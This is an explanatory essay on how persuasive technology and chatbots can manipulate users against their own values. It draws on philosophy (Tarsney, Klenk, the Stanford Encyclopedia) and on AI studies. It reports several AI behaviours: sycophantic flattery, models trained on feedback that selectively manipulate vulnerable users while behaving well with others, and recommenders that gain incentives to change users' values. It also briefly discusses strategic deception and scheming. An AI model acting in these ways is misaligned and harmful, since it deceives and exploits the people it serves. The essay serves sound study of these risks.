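# Manipulation by Persuasive and Conversational Technology: When Influence Works Against a User's Own Values and Reasons

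## Persuasion, coercion and persuasive technology

Manipulation is a way of influencing what other people think, feel or do. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which changes minds by giving reasons, and from coercion, which forces a choice, but they disagree about what manipulation is. Until recently few of them studied the question, and the topic came up mainly in arguments about advertising and in medical ethics, because a patient whom a doctor has manipulated into an operation has arguably not consented to it. Much of the newer interest comes from technology such as social media feeds and chatbots, which can steer people without anyone having planned to trick them. One natural view is that technology manipulates its users when it leads them to act against their own values, goals or reasons. Others disagree, and the dispute depends on a few distinctions, most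 of which are older than the technology.

Whether influence is a problem depends on how it works. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), the philosopher Michael Klenk takes up an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A passenger who warns the driver about an obstacle on the road is influencing the driver, and nobody minds.

### Between persuasion and coercion

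Rational persuasion offers a person facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and is open about its aims. According to Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, it succeeds only if what it offers survives that person's scrutiny. Coercion restricts a person's options by force or threat, but it also works through reasons. A robber with a gun relies on the victim to see that staying alive is a good reason to hand over the wallet. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that one can harm but not coerce a person who does not care about reasons at all.

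A nudge is harder to classify. The economist Richard Thaler and Sunstein introduced the term for a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately builds into a decision so that people will choose better. For example, a cafeteria manager might put fruit at eye level, or a surgeon might mention a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that the surgeon's phrasing makes patients more likely to choose the operation. Defenders of nudging argue that the surgeon has to phrase the figure somehow, so choosing the phrasing on purpose cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, with a major revision in March 2026) answers with an analogy. Some bumping is inevitable on a packed subway train, but that does not entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door just as it closes.

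The same entry opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. He has tried giving her reasons and failed, and he is unwilling to use force. The entry lists ten everyday tactics he could still use. For example, he can make her feel guilty for preferring Y, nag her, or gaslight her by making her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. None of these helps Tonya judge whether X is a good idea, and none removes Y as an option. But they otherwise have little in common. Nagging is pressure that she will almost certainly notice, while gaslighting depends on her not noticing what he is doing. The circumstances also matter, because making Tonya feel guilty about Y may not be manipulation if Y is seriously immoral.

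Some philosophers have tried to define manipulation by its place on a continuum, with persuasion at one end and coercion at the other. In the 1980s Tom Beauchamp took this approach in writing on advertising, and then Ruth Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King did so in a book on informed consent. In one of their cases, a doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug will cause displeasure. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course and could refuse, but takes it because refusing is awkward.

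The continuum from persuasion to coercion describes that patient well enough, but it does not define manipulation. Someone who wears a good suit to a job interview gives the interviewer almost no rational basis for judging what they are like on an ordinary day, so the suit is not rational persuasion. It is not coercion either, because it forces nobody. If manipulation were whatever lies between the two, wearing the suit would be manipulation, which seems absurd. Klenk uses this case in Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) to argue that the grey area is vast and much of it innocent, so finding an influence there tells us little about it. The continuum also depends on what "persuasion" means. Psychologists use the word as a near synonym for influence, while philosophers tend to reserve it for argument. Akbulut and colleagues follow the broad usage and class manipulation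 as one kind of persuasion, so it cannot lie between persuasion and anything else.

Another difficulty arises if the continuum is one of increasing pressure, because gaslighting need not involve much pressure. Tonya may even be grateful to have someone to rely on. But most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure hold only that some manipulation works through pressure.

A false positive is a harmless influence that a criterion classifies as manipulation, like the interview suit. A false negative is a manipulation that the criterion misses, as a pure pressure scale misses gaslighting. Most philosophical work on manipulation looks for cases of both kinds. Jongepier and Klenk are wary of relying too heavily on this method, since the intuitions behind it may be those of a few philosophers in rich Western countries, and manipulation may have no set of conditions that every case meets.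 They still think there are clear central cases, such as Iago's treatment of Othello. Misclassifying a borderline case may therefore not be enough to reject a criterion, but misclassifying Iago's is a serious problem.

### Technology that influences its users

Persuasive technology is designed to change what its users think or do. "Persuasive" here has the broad sense that psychologists give it. Examples include a step counter that congratulates its owner and a display that shows a household how much electricity it is using. People often install such technology because they want to change. Unusually, the influence runs mostly one way, since a program can flatter or shame its user, who has no comparable influence over the program.

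The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for interfaces that trick users into doing things. The best-known example may be the "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start but hard to cancel. Klenk notes that this fits the old categories poorly. A customer who gives up halfway through cancelling has received no reasons and need not have believed anything false. The company also hasn't blocked cancellation firmly enough for "coercion" to seem like the right word.

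It is unclear whether recommender systems, which choose and rank the videos, posts or products a user sees next, involve a trickster at all. Klenk's example is YouTube's system, which is optimised to maximise engagement. The system selects videos because they tend to keep people watching, so its influence is not accidental, even if no engineer intended a particular person to watch until two in the morning.

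Conversational AI, such as chatbots, assistants and AI companions, influences people through dialogue, so it could in principle use most of Irving's repertoire. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of dark patterns to chatbots. It groups the patterns by whether the output shapes what users take to be true or credible, draws them into longer or more frequent use, or steers them towards a particular choice. Such systems can also adapt to the individual. Jongepier and Klenk think personalisation can make manipulation more effective, much as a gaslighter benefits from knowing the victim well. But they add that propaganda has long worked on crowds without personalisation, and that the evidence for psychological profiling is weaker than the firms selling it suggest.

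Optimising a system for engagement or approval can reward influence over users even if nobody intended it. Developers measure which outputs keep people talking or earn a thumbs up, then adjust the system to produce more like them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward signal came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The developers also built models to predict whether a user would carry on within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, and used those predictions to select training examples. In week-long trials that randomly assigned users to the new or the old model, seven of eight models released after launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much active users used them. These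 gains are not evidence of manipulation, since better conversation would also raise engagement. But a reply within ten minutes counts the same whether the user continued because the chat was good or because the chatbot made leaving feel unkind.

Approval has the same weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model whose training had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The model began to flatter people, endorse their doubts and fuel their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it, and the company began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI thinks that several changes combined to cause the problem, and that the ratings probably amplified it. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*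 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to return for more, although the flattery left them less willing to repair a quarrel. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found in simulations that models trained on user feedback learned to identify and manipulate the users on whom it worked, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved properly with everyone else.

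### Values, reasons and what counts as success

Anyone who claims that a technology works against its users has to specify whether it works against their values, goals, preferences or reasons. Suppose a nurse with an early shift is still scrolling at midnight. She values doing her job well, meaning she holds it to be worthwhile. Her goal, the end she set herself, was to be asleep by eleven. Her preference, the option she ranks highest right now, is to watch one more video. A person's reasons are the considerations that count for or against an action for that person, whether or not they have noticed them. The nurse's ward will be short-staffed tomorrow, which is a reason for her to stop even though she has not looked at the rota.

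The four can differ, and an engagement measure records only the nurse's behaviour, from which a developer may infer her preference. Philosophers also disagree about what reasons are. Some tie them to what the person already believes and wants, others to the facts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an open difficulty for any account on which manipulation interferes with our response to reasons. If reasons depend on what the nurse already believes and wants, she has one fewer reason to put the phone down, because she knows nothing about the rota.

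Whether an influence is manipulative is also a separate question from whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the identification question and the evaluation question. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an interrogator, plays on her emotions until she reveals where it is. He has manipulated her, and most people would say he was right to. One can still think that manipulation is always wrong to some degree (*pro tanto* wrong) and that saving lives outweighs that wrong. But the answers to the two questions constrain each other. If manipulation includes all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and is never permissible, then it is impermissible to wear a suit to a job interview to make a good impression.

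If manipulation were defined as wrongful influence, the definition would be simpler, but calling a feed manipulative would not explain what is wrong with it. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to such definitions on roughly these grounds, and most of the field has agreed.

Manipulative influence is an attempt or process of influence that counts as manipulation, whether or not it succeeds. Manipulated behaviour is what a person does or believes because such an influence worked on them. If Irving nags Tonya for a week to do X and she does Y anyway, his manipulative influence has produced no manipulated behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues used this distinction in their study of 10,101 people. They counted how often a model used manipulative cues and separately measured how far participants' beliefs and actions shifted. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the shifts. A shift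 doesn't prove manipulation either, since an honest argument in the same conversation may have produced it, so the researchers call their second measure "persuasive efficacy".

### Three places to look

The against-values criterion defines manipulation by its outcome for the user. Under this criterion, an influence is manipulative if it leads people away from what they value or would endorse, perhaps under what the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls semi-ideal conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. One reason to start with outcomes is that they are what people usually complain about. Jongepier and Klenk object that the same bad outcome can come about in many ways. Coercion also leaves people worse off by their own standards, and so can honest advice that turns out badly.

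Other criteria concern how an influence works, regardless of its result. For example, an influence might be manipulative because it is hidden, so that the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware. Under such criteria, manipulation can benefit its target. These criteria also require distinguishing fair processes from unfair ones, which is hard when fear or guilt can distort a person's view of a decision but can also be the right response to it.

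Another approach considers why the influencer chose a particular means. On Klenk's account, the mark of manipulation is a kind of indifference, in which the influencer aims at an effect and does not choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the target. For example, two apps might send the same notification that an old friend has posted for the first time in a year. One sends it because its designers thought users would want to know, and the other because trials showed that it brings lapsed users back. Users may respond to both in the same way, but the notifications were chosen for different reasons. The explanation for why a means was chosen does not have to involve anyone's intentions. For a recommender system, it may be no more than the quantity that its engineers set it to maximise.

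## Manipulation as leading people away from their own values

The against-values criterion comes in several versions, which can give different verdicts on the same piece of technology.

### Four versions of the criterion

Suppose the nurse is still scrolling at midnight when her feed starts the next video by itself, and she watches it. By the standard of her present desires, the feed has not manipulated her, because she most wants another video right now. This standard clears almost any technology that pleases people at the time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and flagged those that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

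People set goals based on the information they have, and honest information often gives them a good reason to drop one. If manipulation means leading someone away from her stated goals, the feed manipulated the nurse, because she had set herself a bedtime of eleven. But by that standard, a colleague would also have manipulated her by texting at half past ten to say that the early shift was off, if she had then stayed up to watch a film.

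A third version compares what the nurse does with what she would endorse if she had the facts and thought about them. By this test, the colleague did not manipulate her, but the feed probably did, since the ward will be short-staffed tomorrow and she cares about her work. Another nurse in the same position might decide on reflection that an hour of videos is the only time she has to herself, in which case the same feed has not manipulated her.

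The last version takes the reasons a person has as its standard. If reasons depend on the facts and not on anyone's attitudes, the short-staffed ward counts against the video for both nurses, whatever either would endorse. The verdict then doesn't vary with the user's outlook, but someone else has to say what her reasons are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are also several kinds of reason to choose from, such as moral and prudential ones.

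### Tarsney's definition

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) turns the third version into a definition for language models, and proposes it as a stricter standard than the one people apply to each other. We tolerate a car maker that advertises its safety award and leaves out the more credible award that went to a competitor. People are roughly as clever as each other and know what advertisements are like, so the damage is manageable. An AI system that writes personal messages to millions of people, or one that people trust completely, might do much more harm with equally mild tricks. Tarsney says he relies so blindly on navigation apps that one could easily route him past particular billboards.

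He sets three requirements for a definition. It should cover more than false statements, because a politician who knows a plan will raise everyone's taxes can mislead by truthfully saying that "some people" may pay more. It should not depend on attributing mental states to the machine. And it should judge an influence by the user's own standard, not by an outside view of what is true or good for her.

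Under this definition, a statement (any stretch of language a system produces) is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to shift what the addressee does further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. In those conditions, she has been shown all the available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the choice is.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. The conditions are only semi-ideal because they leave out unpublished facts and do not assume that the user reasons well, draws the right conclusions from what she reads or has unlimited time. Tarsney wants conditions that researchers could roughly create for real people to find out what they think, which nobody can do for a perfectly rational, all-knowing version of a user.

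A person's fully informed counterpart "endorses" something if she would regard it as appropriate for the actual person in her actual circumstances. What the counterpart would do herself is a poor guide to this. For example, someone who knows little about mortgages should perhaps read more before signing one, even though her fully informed counterpart would have no need to.

Tarsney decides whether a statement moved someone "further away" by comparing the option she would have chosen without any intervention from the speaker with the option the statement tends to make her choose. The statement is manipulative if she would regard the second option as worse from the semi-ideal standpoint. His definition of deception has the same form but concerns beliefs, where distance is easier to measure. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that a supplement works, and would say 60% under semi-ideal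 conditions. A chatbot that lowers her estimate to 20% deceives her. So does one that raises it to 95%, because her estimate is then off by 35 points instead of 30.

### The user's standard and the machine's mind

Under an objective standard, speech would be manipulative if it led people to act in ways that are in fact harmful. A system could meet this standard and still exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to people who care too little about the long term. Tarsney thinks we would intuitively call that manipulation. Allowing such exaggeration would also require someone to judge what is good for people, and where that is controversial, the developer or regulator would in practice make the judgement.

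However, his definition of manipulation does not quite rule out this case. Many of the people who exercise because of the exaggeration would endorse exercising if they had the facts and time to think. The exaggeration moves them towards behaviour they would endorse, so it is not manipulative under his definition. It is still deceptive, because it distorts what they believe about the benefits, so the two definitions together prohibit it.

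He leaves out the machine's mental states partly because philosophers disagree about whether language models have any, and partly because it would be hard to tell which ones a given model had. His main reason is the practical one that a system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects to this approach in the case of deception because definitions based on behaviour alone lump strategic deception together with simpler, less dangerous kinds and give researchers little guidance on what to look for inside a model. Berger proposes "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", which are any internal states that guide behaviour the way beliefs and desires do. Even a thermostat has them in a very limited form. A system strategically deceives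 someone if it causes them to hold a false belief while g-believing the truth, and does so because it g-desires that they hold the false belief and g-believes that its behaviour will bring this about.

This seems useful for checking whether a model is scheming, but less useful for protecting users. A sales chatbot may have learned that a certain phrase sells subscriptions but not represent anything about what its customers believe, which wouldn't make the customers any better off.

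The definition covers only statements, which is a more awkward limit for persuasive technology, though Tarsney thinks much of his discussion also applies to images and video. The definition therefore excludes a feed's ranking and a cancel button hidden five screens deep. The natural extension is to replace "statement" with "influence."

### The yearly plan

Tarsney describes how one could test a system directly by comparing what people choose without it, what they choose after exposure to it, and what they endorse in the best approximation to semi-ideal conditions. Suppose a company sells a subscription by the month or by the year, and 40% of users choose the yearly plan without an assistant. With a chatbot assistant on the page, 60% choose it. After getting full information and time to reflect, 35% endorse it for themselves.

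If the company assigned users to the groups at random, the assistant raised the share choosing the yearly plan by 20 percentage points. The gap between what users choose and what they would endorse grew from 5 points to 25. Of every 100 users with the assistant, 60 choose the yearly plan and only 35 would endorse it, so at least 25 end up with a plan they would not endorse. This looks like manipulation under the extended definition. Moving the share to 37% would have narrowed the gap, while cutting it to 15% would have widened the gap in the other direction by discouraging people from choosing a plan they would endorse.

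But we cannot tell from the shares who changed their minds. The natural guess is that 35 people rightly choose the yearly plan with or without the assistant, five choose it by mistake, and the assistant adds 20 more mistaken buyers. The assistant might instead have moved 50 people to the plan they would endorse and nobody the wrong way. Suppose that, without the assistant, none of the 40 people who choose the yearly plan would endorse it, and the 35 who would endorse it all pay monthly. If the assistant talks all 35 into the yearly plan and 15 of the 40 out of it, 60 people still end up on the yearly plan. At the other extreme, the assistant might have moved 90 people the wrong way and nobody the right way, by talking all 35 who would endorse the yearly plan out of it and 55 others into it. Both extremes are unlikely, but we cannot rule them out from the shares alone.

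A better study would have to record each person's choice before the assistant intervenes, afterwards, and again after reflection. But people who have already picked a plan may stick to it. An average can also hide a small group of victims. The simulated chatbots that learned to manipulate 2% of their users, and behaved properly with everyone else, might barely change the average.

The 40% baseline is also questionable. It is supposed to be what users choose without the speaker's intervention, but the same company designed the page on which the assistant appears. If that page had already pushed 80% of users into the yearly plan, an assistant that brought the figure down to 60% would count as an improvement. A similar problem arises with a single customer. Suppose she is about to buy the worst of three plans, and the assistant hides the best one to sell her the middle one. She ends up with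 a plan she considers better than the one she would have bought, so the assistant has not manipulated her on this definition.

### Leading people astray without manipulating them

Many influences that lead people away from what they would endorse don't seem manipulative. A chatbot whose information nobody has updated might tell a customer that the yearly plan includes a feature the company dropped that morning. Or someone who is trying to gamble less might ask an assistant when the casino closes, get a correct answer and go. The first case is an honest error, and in the second, the person goes mostly because of weak will.

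Tarsney's account has a stranger result because it doesn't assume that people reason well. Suppose a man would refuse a vaccine even after a week with everything published about it, because he reasons badly about small risks. A chatbot gives him an accurate two-minute summary, and he gets vaccinated. The summary moved him away from the choice he would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, so it is manipulative on this account, which is a serious drawback of avoiding paternalism this way.

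The words "tends to" exclude the occasional mistake from the definition, but not a chatbot that makes the same mistake with every customer. A better defence is that the definition is a standard for AI, and that Tarsney is openly willing to cover behaviour that nobody would call manipulative in a human. If a company's chatbot keeps misdescribing its plans, the company should fix it, whether or not the problem is called manipulation. That might reasonably satisfy a regulator, but it doesn't distinguish a feed that manipulates its users from one that merely serves them badly.

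Another option is to add a second condition. The political theorist Robert Goodin's 1980 test, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks both whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the "putative will" of the people subject to it. The philosopher Anne Barnhill combines the two elements differently, defining manipulation as influence that makes people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for such states, in ways that are typically not in their self-interest. Neither account counts the accurate vaccine summary or the casino's closing time as manipulation. But both now depend largely on how the influence operates, and Goodin's test also doesn't count nagging as manipulation, because nagging need not deceive anyone.

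Weakness of will can depend on how the influence operates. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has suggested that a manipulator can wear down people's resistance to temptation until they form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. An assistant that gives a gambler the casino's hours once, when asked, is different from one that brings up the casino every evening until the gambler gives in, even though the gambler ends up at the casino in both cases.

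### The smoker who quits

The criterion also has trouble with manipulation that leads people towards their own values. Suppose a woman wants to quit smoking and would still want to after reflection. Her health app, which has no test for lung damage, tells her that a recording of her cough shows early signs of it. This frightens her into quitting. By the criterion, the app has not manipulated her, because it got her to do what she would endorse on reflection. But most people would probably say it manipulated her for her own good.

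The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to get her to stick to her decision. The entry treats the tactic as manipulation even though it arguably supports her autonomy. Whether such manipulation is wrong is a separate question.

Tarsney can answer the smoker case by saying that the app's lie is deceptive even if it is not manipulative. But the case doesn't need a lie. Suppose a companion app turns cold whenever the smoker admits to a cigarette and becomes affectionate after she has gone a day without one. She believes nothing false about smoking, and she quits because she cannot bear the coldness. That looks like emotional blackmail, and neither definition covers it.

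One could reply that the smoker would endorse quitting but not being frightened or blackmailed into it. That may be true, although some smokers would be grateful. But this reply appeals to her values about how others influence her, so the criterion no longer concerns only the outcome. Another reply is that apps that lie tend to lead people astray in the long run. When she discovers that the test was fake, she may ignore the next warning, which could be real. This is plausible in general, but it would be odd if whether the app manipulated her depended on what she does months later.

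The version based on reasons handles this case better. The philosopher Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. The smoker had good reasons to quit, but she quit because of lung damage that the app made up. Renzo's account correctly counts her as manipulated, at least if someone intended the trick, because its verdict depends on how she came to quit as well as whether she should have.

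### Can a manipulated person be autonomous?

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that manipulation need not take away autonomy, though people often assume it does. Autonomy is roughly the ability to govern one's life by one's own reasons. They are responding to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who hold that online manipulation violates its targets' autonomy. According to Susser and his colleagues, autonomous people can consider their choices and act on them, and on reflection they endorse both their ends and their grounds for acting.

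Klenk and Hancock read this as a claim about concepts, like the claim that all bachelors are unmarried. They think the connection is more like the one between bottles and plastic, since many bottles are plastic but you have to check. Likewise, researchers who find that a technology manipulates its users still have to investigate whether the users have lost any autonomy.

Klenk and Hancock's counterexample is an imaginary app called Breakthrough, whose maker wants people to free themselves from convention. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations may have shaped their choices, and gives them chances to reconsider. Cordula, a keen user, stops seeing several old friends, whom she now thinks she saw only out of convention, and trains for a triathlon. She is happy with the change. She can evaluate her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and she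 responds to reasons for and against what she does, so she is autonomous on both theories they consider. Yet they have a "nagging sense" that she has handed over too much of her life to the app, and they conclude that it manipulates her.

The example is too weak for the argument. A good friend might do much the same thing, reminding people of their goals and encouraging them to reflect, and a reader who does not share the nagging sense will say that the app persuaded Cordula. The smoker is a clearer case of manipulation, but her case does not refute Susser and colleagues, because she would not endorse the reasons for which she quit.

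Klenk and Hancock also make a more general argument. If Cordula endorses her new life, one can ask how she came to endorse it, whether her reasons were really her own, and how she came to accept those reasons. She could have been manipulated at any point. A theory that required the whole history to be free of manipulation would leave hardly anyone autonomous. This argument is more convincing, but it shows only that people can be autonomous now despite past manipulation. The manipulation may still have reduced their autonomy when it happened.

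The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation typically relies on its targets to make their own choices, and so does not undermine their autonomy at all. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that false beliefs make people less able to achieve the goals they have autonomously chosen, which is plausibly some kind of loss of autonomy.

Cordula's story is awkward for the against-values criterion because her endorsement came partly from the app. If a technology can change what its users value, their approval of the result is weak evidence that it did not manipulate them.

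### Who knows what a user values?

Unless the standard is users' present desires, applying the criterion requires knowing things about them that their behaviour may not reveal. Tarsney's solution is to give people the information and the time, then ask what they endorse. This avoids guesswork, but their answers may depend on how the information is ordered and worded, just as patients may choose differently when a surgeon mentions survival rates instead of fatality rates. Tarsney also estimates that evaluating one model this way would take at least thousands of hours of human work.

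Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. They define values as principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences. Because such values rarely appear in a transcript, the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm. For example, they rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality.

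They also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as users who had sent a message the chatbot wrote and later said "it wasn't me". In 0.018% of conversations, about one in 5,500, they found signs that users had acted against their own values. This is probably an undercount, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it so. But counting regret can also overstate manipulation, because people sometimes regret following honest advice that turned out badly. The study measured more than manipulation. In one of its examples, a person short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest. If the draft misstates her position by mistake and she submits it, she has acted against her values without being manipulated.

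A chatbot might be able to infer its users' values from ordinary conversation. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat with a companion called Day. They sent it an average of 159 messages over 24 days. An AI model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a 57-item questionnaire about values. Its predictions matched the person's own answers exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point on a six-point scale 63.6% of the time, compared with about 44% for random guessing. When the participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 chose the one based on their own answers and five chose the one based on the AI's predictions.

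Some of the errors were predictable, because the model tended to assume that people didn't care about subjects they hadn't mentioned. One man had rated the security and stability of his country at 5 out of 6, but the subject had never come up in his chats, so the model gave it a 2. It rated another participant low on wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. The participants' own answers were also an imperfect standard. One woman realised from the model's answers that she had misread some of the questions.

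A system with an accurate profile of people's values could still use it to steer them, a risk Yun and colleagues call "weaponized empathy". They also found that the AI's explanations could change what people said about themselves. After reading why the model had given national security a 2, the man who had rated it 5 began to think the model was right. If that happens often, asking users what they value will not be an independent check on a chatbot that has already told them what it thinks they value.

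## When technology changes the user's values

If a system can change its users' values, and not only the values they report, they may be content with an outcome they would once have rejected.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, which satisfies her more than encouraging good habits would. She eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who gave the instructions might have been horrified.

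The assistant led Alice astray if we judge by the values she started with, but not if we judge by the values she has now. Asking what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions helps if the assistant misled her about the risks, because learning the facts might revive her old worries. It doesn't help if she knows the risks and no longer minds them.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which long interaction gradually shifts users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. The system then appears to serve wishes that it shaped.

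### A recommender that plans ahead

A system can change a user's values without anyone designing it to. For example, a news app might show a user three items in a row, each producing some engagement. A moderate item always produces 0.5 units. The first extreme item produces only 0.4 because she finds it slightly unpleasant, but it changes her taste so that later extreme items produce 0.8 each.

Three moderate items earn 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, and three extreme ones earn 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.0. A recommender that maximizes reward on only the next item will always choose the moderate one, for 0.5 rather than 0.4. If it plans two items ahead, the extreme pair wins by 1.2 to 1.0, and each further item adds 0.3 to the lead. Changing the user yields 0.1 less reward at the start, and a longer planning horizon (the number of steps over which the system adds up its reward) leaves more time to make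 up the loss.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a user can change from one set of values to another but cannot change back. If the second set allows a higher average reward in the long run than the system could get by leaving the user alone, the system will always get more reward over a long enough horizon by changing the user.

Shortening the horizon does not reliably solve the problem, though. Clickbait gets more clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will keep choosing it, while one that plans further ahead may not. According to the same paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

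### Finding the incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check whether a system would benefit from changing its users. It uses causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what. A decision node represents the system's choice, a utility node represents what its training rewards, and structure nodes represent everything else that matters. An arrow into a decision node shows the information the system has when it chooses. Any other arrow means that one thing directly affects another.

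For the news app, the decision is the whole plan for the three items, the utility is total engagement, and the user's values are a structure node. One arrow runs from the plan directly to engagement, because some items attract more clicks than others. Another runs from the plan to the user's values, and a third from her values to engagement. The plan can therefore raise engagement directly or by changing her values.

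A system has an instrumental control incentive over something if influencing it is a means of getting more utility. It has one over a user's values if the total utility of its best plan would differ had the plan affected those values in some other way, with everything else the same. The news app's best plan is to show three extreme items, which earn a total of 2.0. If the user saw the same items but had the values she would have had after three moderate ones, each extreme item would earn 0.4, for a total of 1.2. The totals differ, so the app has an instrumental control incentive over her values.

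In symbols, the incentive exists if E[U with V set to V(d)] ≠ E[U] for every optimal plan. U is total engagement, V is the user's values, V(d) is what those values would have been under some other plan d, and E is the expected value given the information the system has when it chooses.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the thing in question, to the utility. An engineer who finds no such path can therefore rule out the incentive without knowing any of the numbers. But finding a path doesn't show that the incentive exists or how strong it is, and the method is reliable only if the engineer has drawn the right arrows.

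The diagram also suggests a fix. The developers could reward the app for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user as she originally was, instead of the clicks the app gets. Three extreme items would then score 1.2 and three moderate ones 1.5, so the app would gain nothing by changing her.

A user's preferences may change even when a system has no incentive to change them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the method of removing this incentive to what they call "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They tested the method on simulated users who became more interested in whatever they saw. It slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and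 even random recommendations caused some drift.

### From an incentive to manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, organise possible definitions of manipulation around incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They think an incentive to change users is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system with such an incentive may have too little data or training to act on it, and an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance. Language models may also learn to manipulate people by imitating human writing.

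Requiring intent would separate flukes from systematic behaviour. On one account, a system intends an action if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that action affects some objective, which need not involve consciousness. One possible test is to change how the influence works and see whether the system adapts. For example, if extreme items no longer changed anyone's taste, a tester could retrain a news app and see whether it stopped showing them. But there is no agreed way to measure intent, so a definition that relies on it would be hard to apply.

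One argument that manipulation probably requires covertness is that people who know about an influence and accept it have been persuaded, while those who know about it and don't accept it have been coerced. This seems hasty. If Tonya knows that Irving is nagging her and doesn't accept it, he hasn't coerced her, because she can still say no. It is also unclear what users would have to be unaware of. They might not know that a feed has a ranking system, how that system ranks posts, or how its developers trained it.

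An influence is usually considered harmful if people would have been better off without it. When the influence changes their values, anyone assessing the harm has to decide what would have happened otherwise and which values to use in judging whether they are better off.

### Which values should be the baseline?

How we judge the news app depends on the baseline. If we assume, in the app's favor, that engagement measures how much the user values an item at the time, the totals are as follows.

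| Values used to judge the items | Three moderate items | Three extreme items |
|---|---|---|
| Her values as each item appears | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Her initial values | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Her final values under each plan | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Her values without the app, if they would have stayed the same | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Her values without the app, if friends would have drawn her towards extreme news | 1.5 | 1.7 |

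The last row assumes that, without the app, she would have come to value extreme items at 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7, and would still have valued moderate ones at 0.5.

Judging by her initial values correctly condemns the shift to extreme news, but people also change for the better. Carroll and colleagues (2024) illustrate what they call "lock-in" with a therapy chatbot that learns at the start what a client called Charlie approves of. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may go on encouraging them, even if he would soon have begun to question them.

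Judging by a person's initial values can also favor changing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial values would push him into that life and keep him in it.

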